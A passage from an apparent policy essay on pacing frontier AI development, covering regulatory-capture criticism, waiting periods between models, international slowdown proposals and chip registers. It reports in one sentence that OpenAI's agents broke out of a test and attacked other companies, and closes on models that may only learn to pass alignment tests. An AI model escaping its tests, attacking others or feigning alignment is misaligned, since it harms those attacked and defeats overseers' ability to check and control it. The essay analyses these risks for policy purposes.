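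David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The worry is reasonable, because if the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Exempting small developers would remove much of this burden, though some of them may one day build dangerous models cheaply.

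Parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would probably ask for a federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. A rule also isn't bad just because a company benefits from it. DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes when governments restricted CFCs, but the restrictions still protected the ozone layer.

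A law that requires tests can't supply a good measure of alignment. For now, regulators could set targets for things they can measure, such as how quickly a company detects a serious incident or what share of planted defects its auditors find. Real defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that their chances could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

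### Ways to gain time

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

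A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had led OpenAI to pause its own training. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September major developers backed Amodei's first call to slow down, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three state laws urged the companies to work together on pacing.

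*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to pace AI development. Governments could limit resources such as computing power, require a model to pass safety tests before work on a stronger one continues, or cap the amount of progress in a given period. Leicht thinks that resource limits are easy to measure and agree on but also easy to evade, since a company might label research as customer service. Safety tests have wide support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. But such a rule depends on tests that can detect those abilities.

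Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new model before using it to help build the next one. This would allow at most four such rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. The wait would slow development little when each model takes many months to build. It would matter most if AI became able to build its successor in a few weeks, because people would then have the least time to check the results.

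Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would still allow 26 rounds a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. It suggests that companies won't adopt the full waiting period unless their rivals have to do the same. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count chips from a building's power use but can't tell from outside which model is writing a company's code.

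Amodei opposes a complete pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose large benefits in medicine and other fields, and careful developers can build AI safely. Leicht adds that stopping and later restarting in a worse position would be a blunder. Amodei's third reason is the most doubtful, since METR found Anthropic's evidence about misalignment far from adequate. People would lose benefits during a delay of months, but the delay would be worth it if it made a catastrophe even slightly less likely.

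The danger from rivals depends on how far ahead the leader is. If a country has a six-month lead and slows to three quarters of its rival's pace, the lead lasts two years. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to preserve it. Those two years could be very useful for fixing software and testing safeguards. After that, the leader would need an agreement with its rival or would have to speed up again.

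Extra time helps only if people use it. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety work. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing these issues improved security, though many may have been minor, but it does little to show whether the next model will be aligned.

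Slowing down might even help people who want AI to advance quickly, because a moderate limit on its pace could prevent a harsher reaction later. Leicht expects politicians to step in eventually, and thinks that without a prepared plan they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models. Preparation helped in the CFC negotiations, where governments could tighten the limits quickly in 1990 and 1992 because they already had a treaty to amend.

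### What policy can't decide

Governments could supply money, outside testing and waiting periods within a few years if they chose to, but their ability to verify an agreement will shrink if they wait. Once every new chip is registered, inspectors have to search only for the older ones, and each year without a register adds millions of chips that someone might later hide. Recording where new chips go would therefore be worthwhile even before any treaty exists. It commits no country to slowing down, and the ability to verify an agreement would be very hard to recover once lost.

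Other conditions depend on how AI turns out to work. A law can't stop the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model from falling, or keep safety methods from also making models more capable. Most importantly, nobody knows whether people will be able to tell an aligned model from one that has only learned to pass the tests. Research may solve this problem, and governments can pay for much more of it. Until the problem is solved, any agreement will have to limit things people can count, such as chips and days of training, even though these are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.
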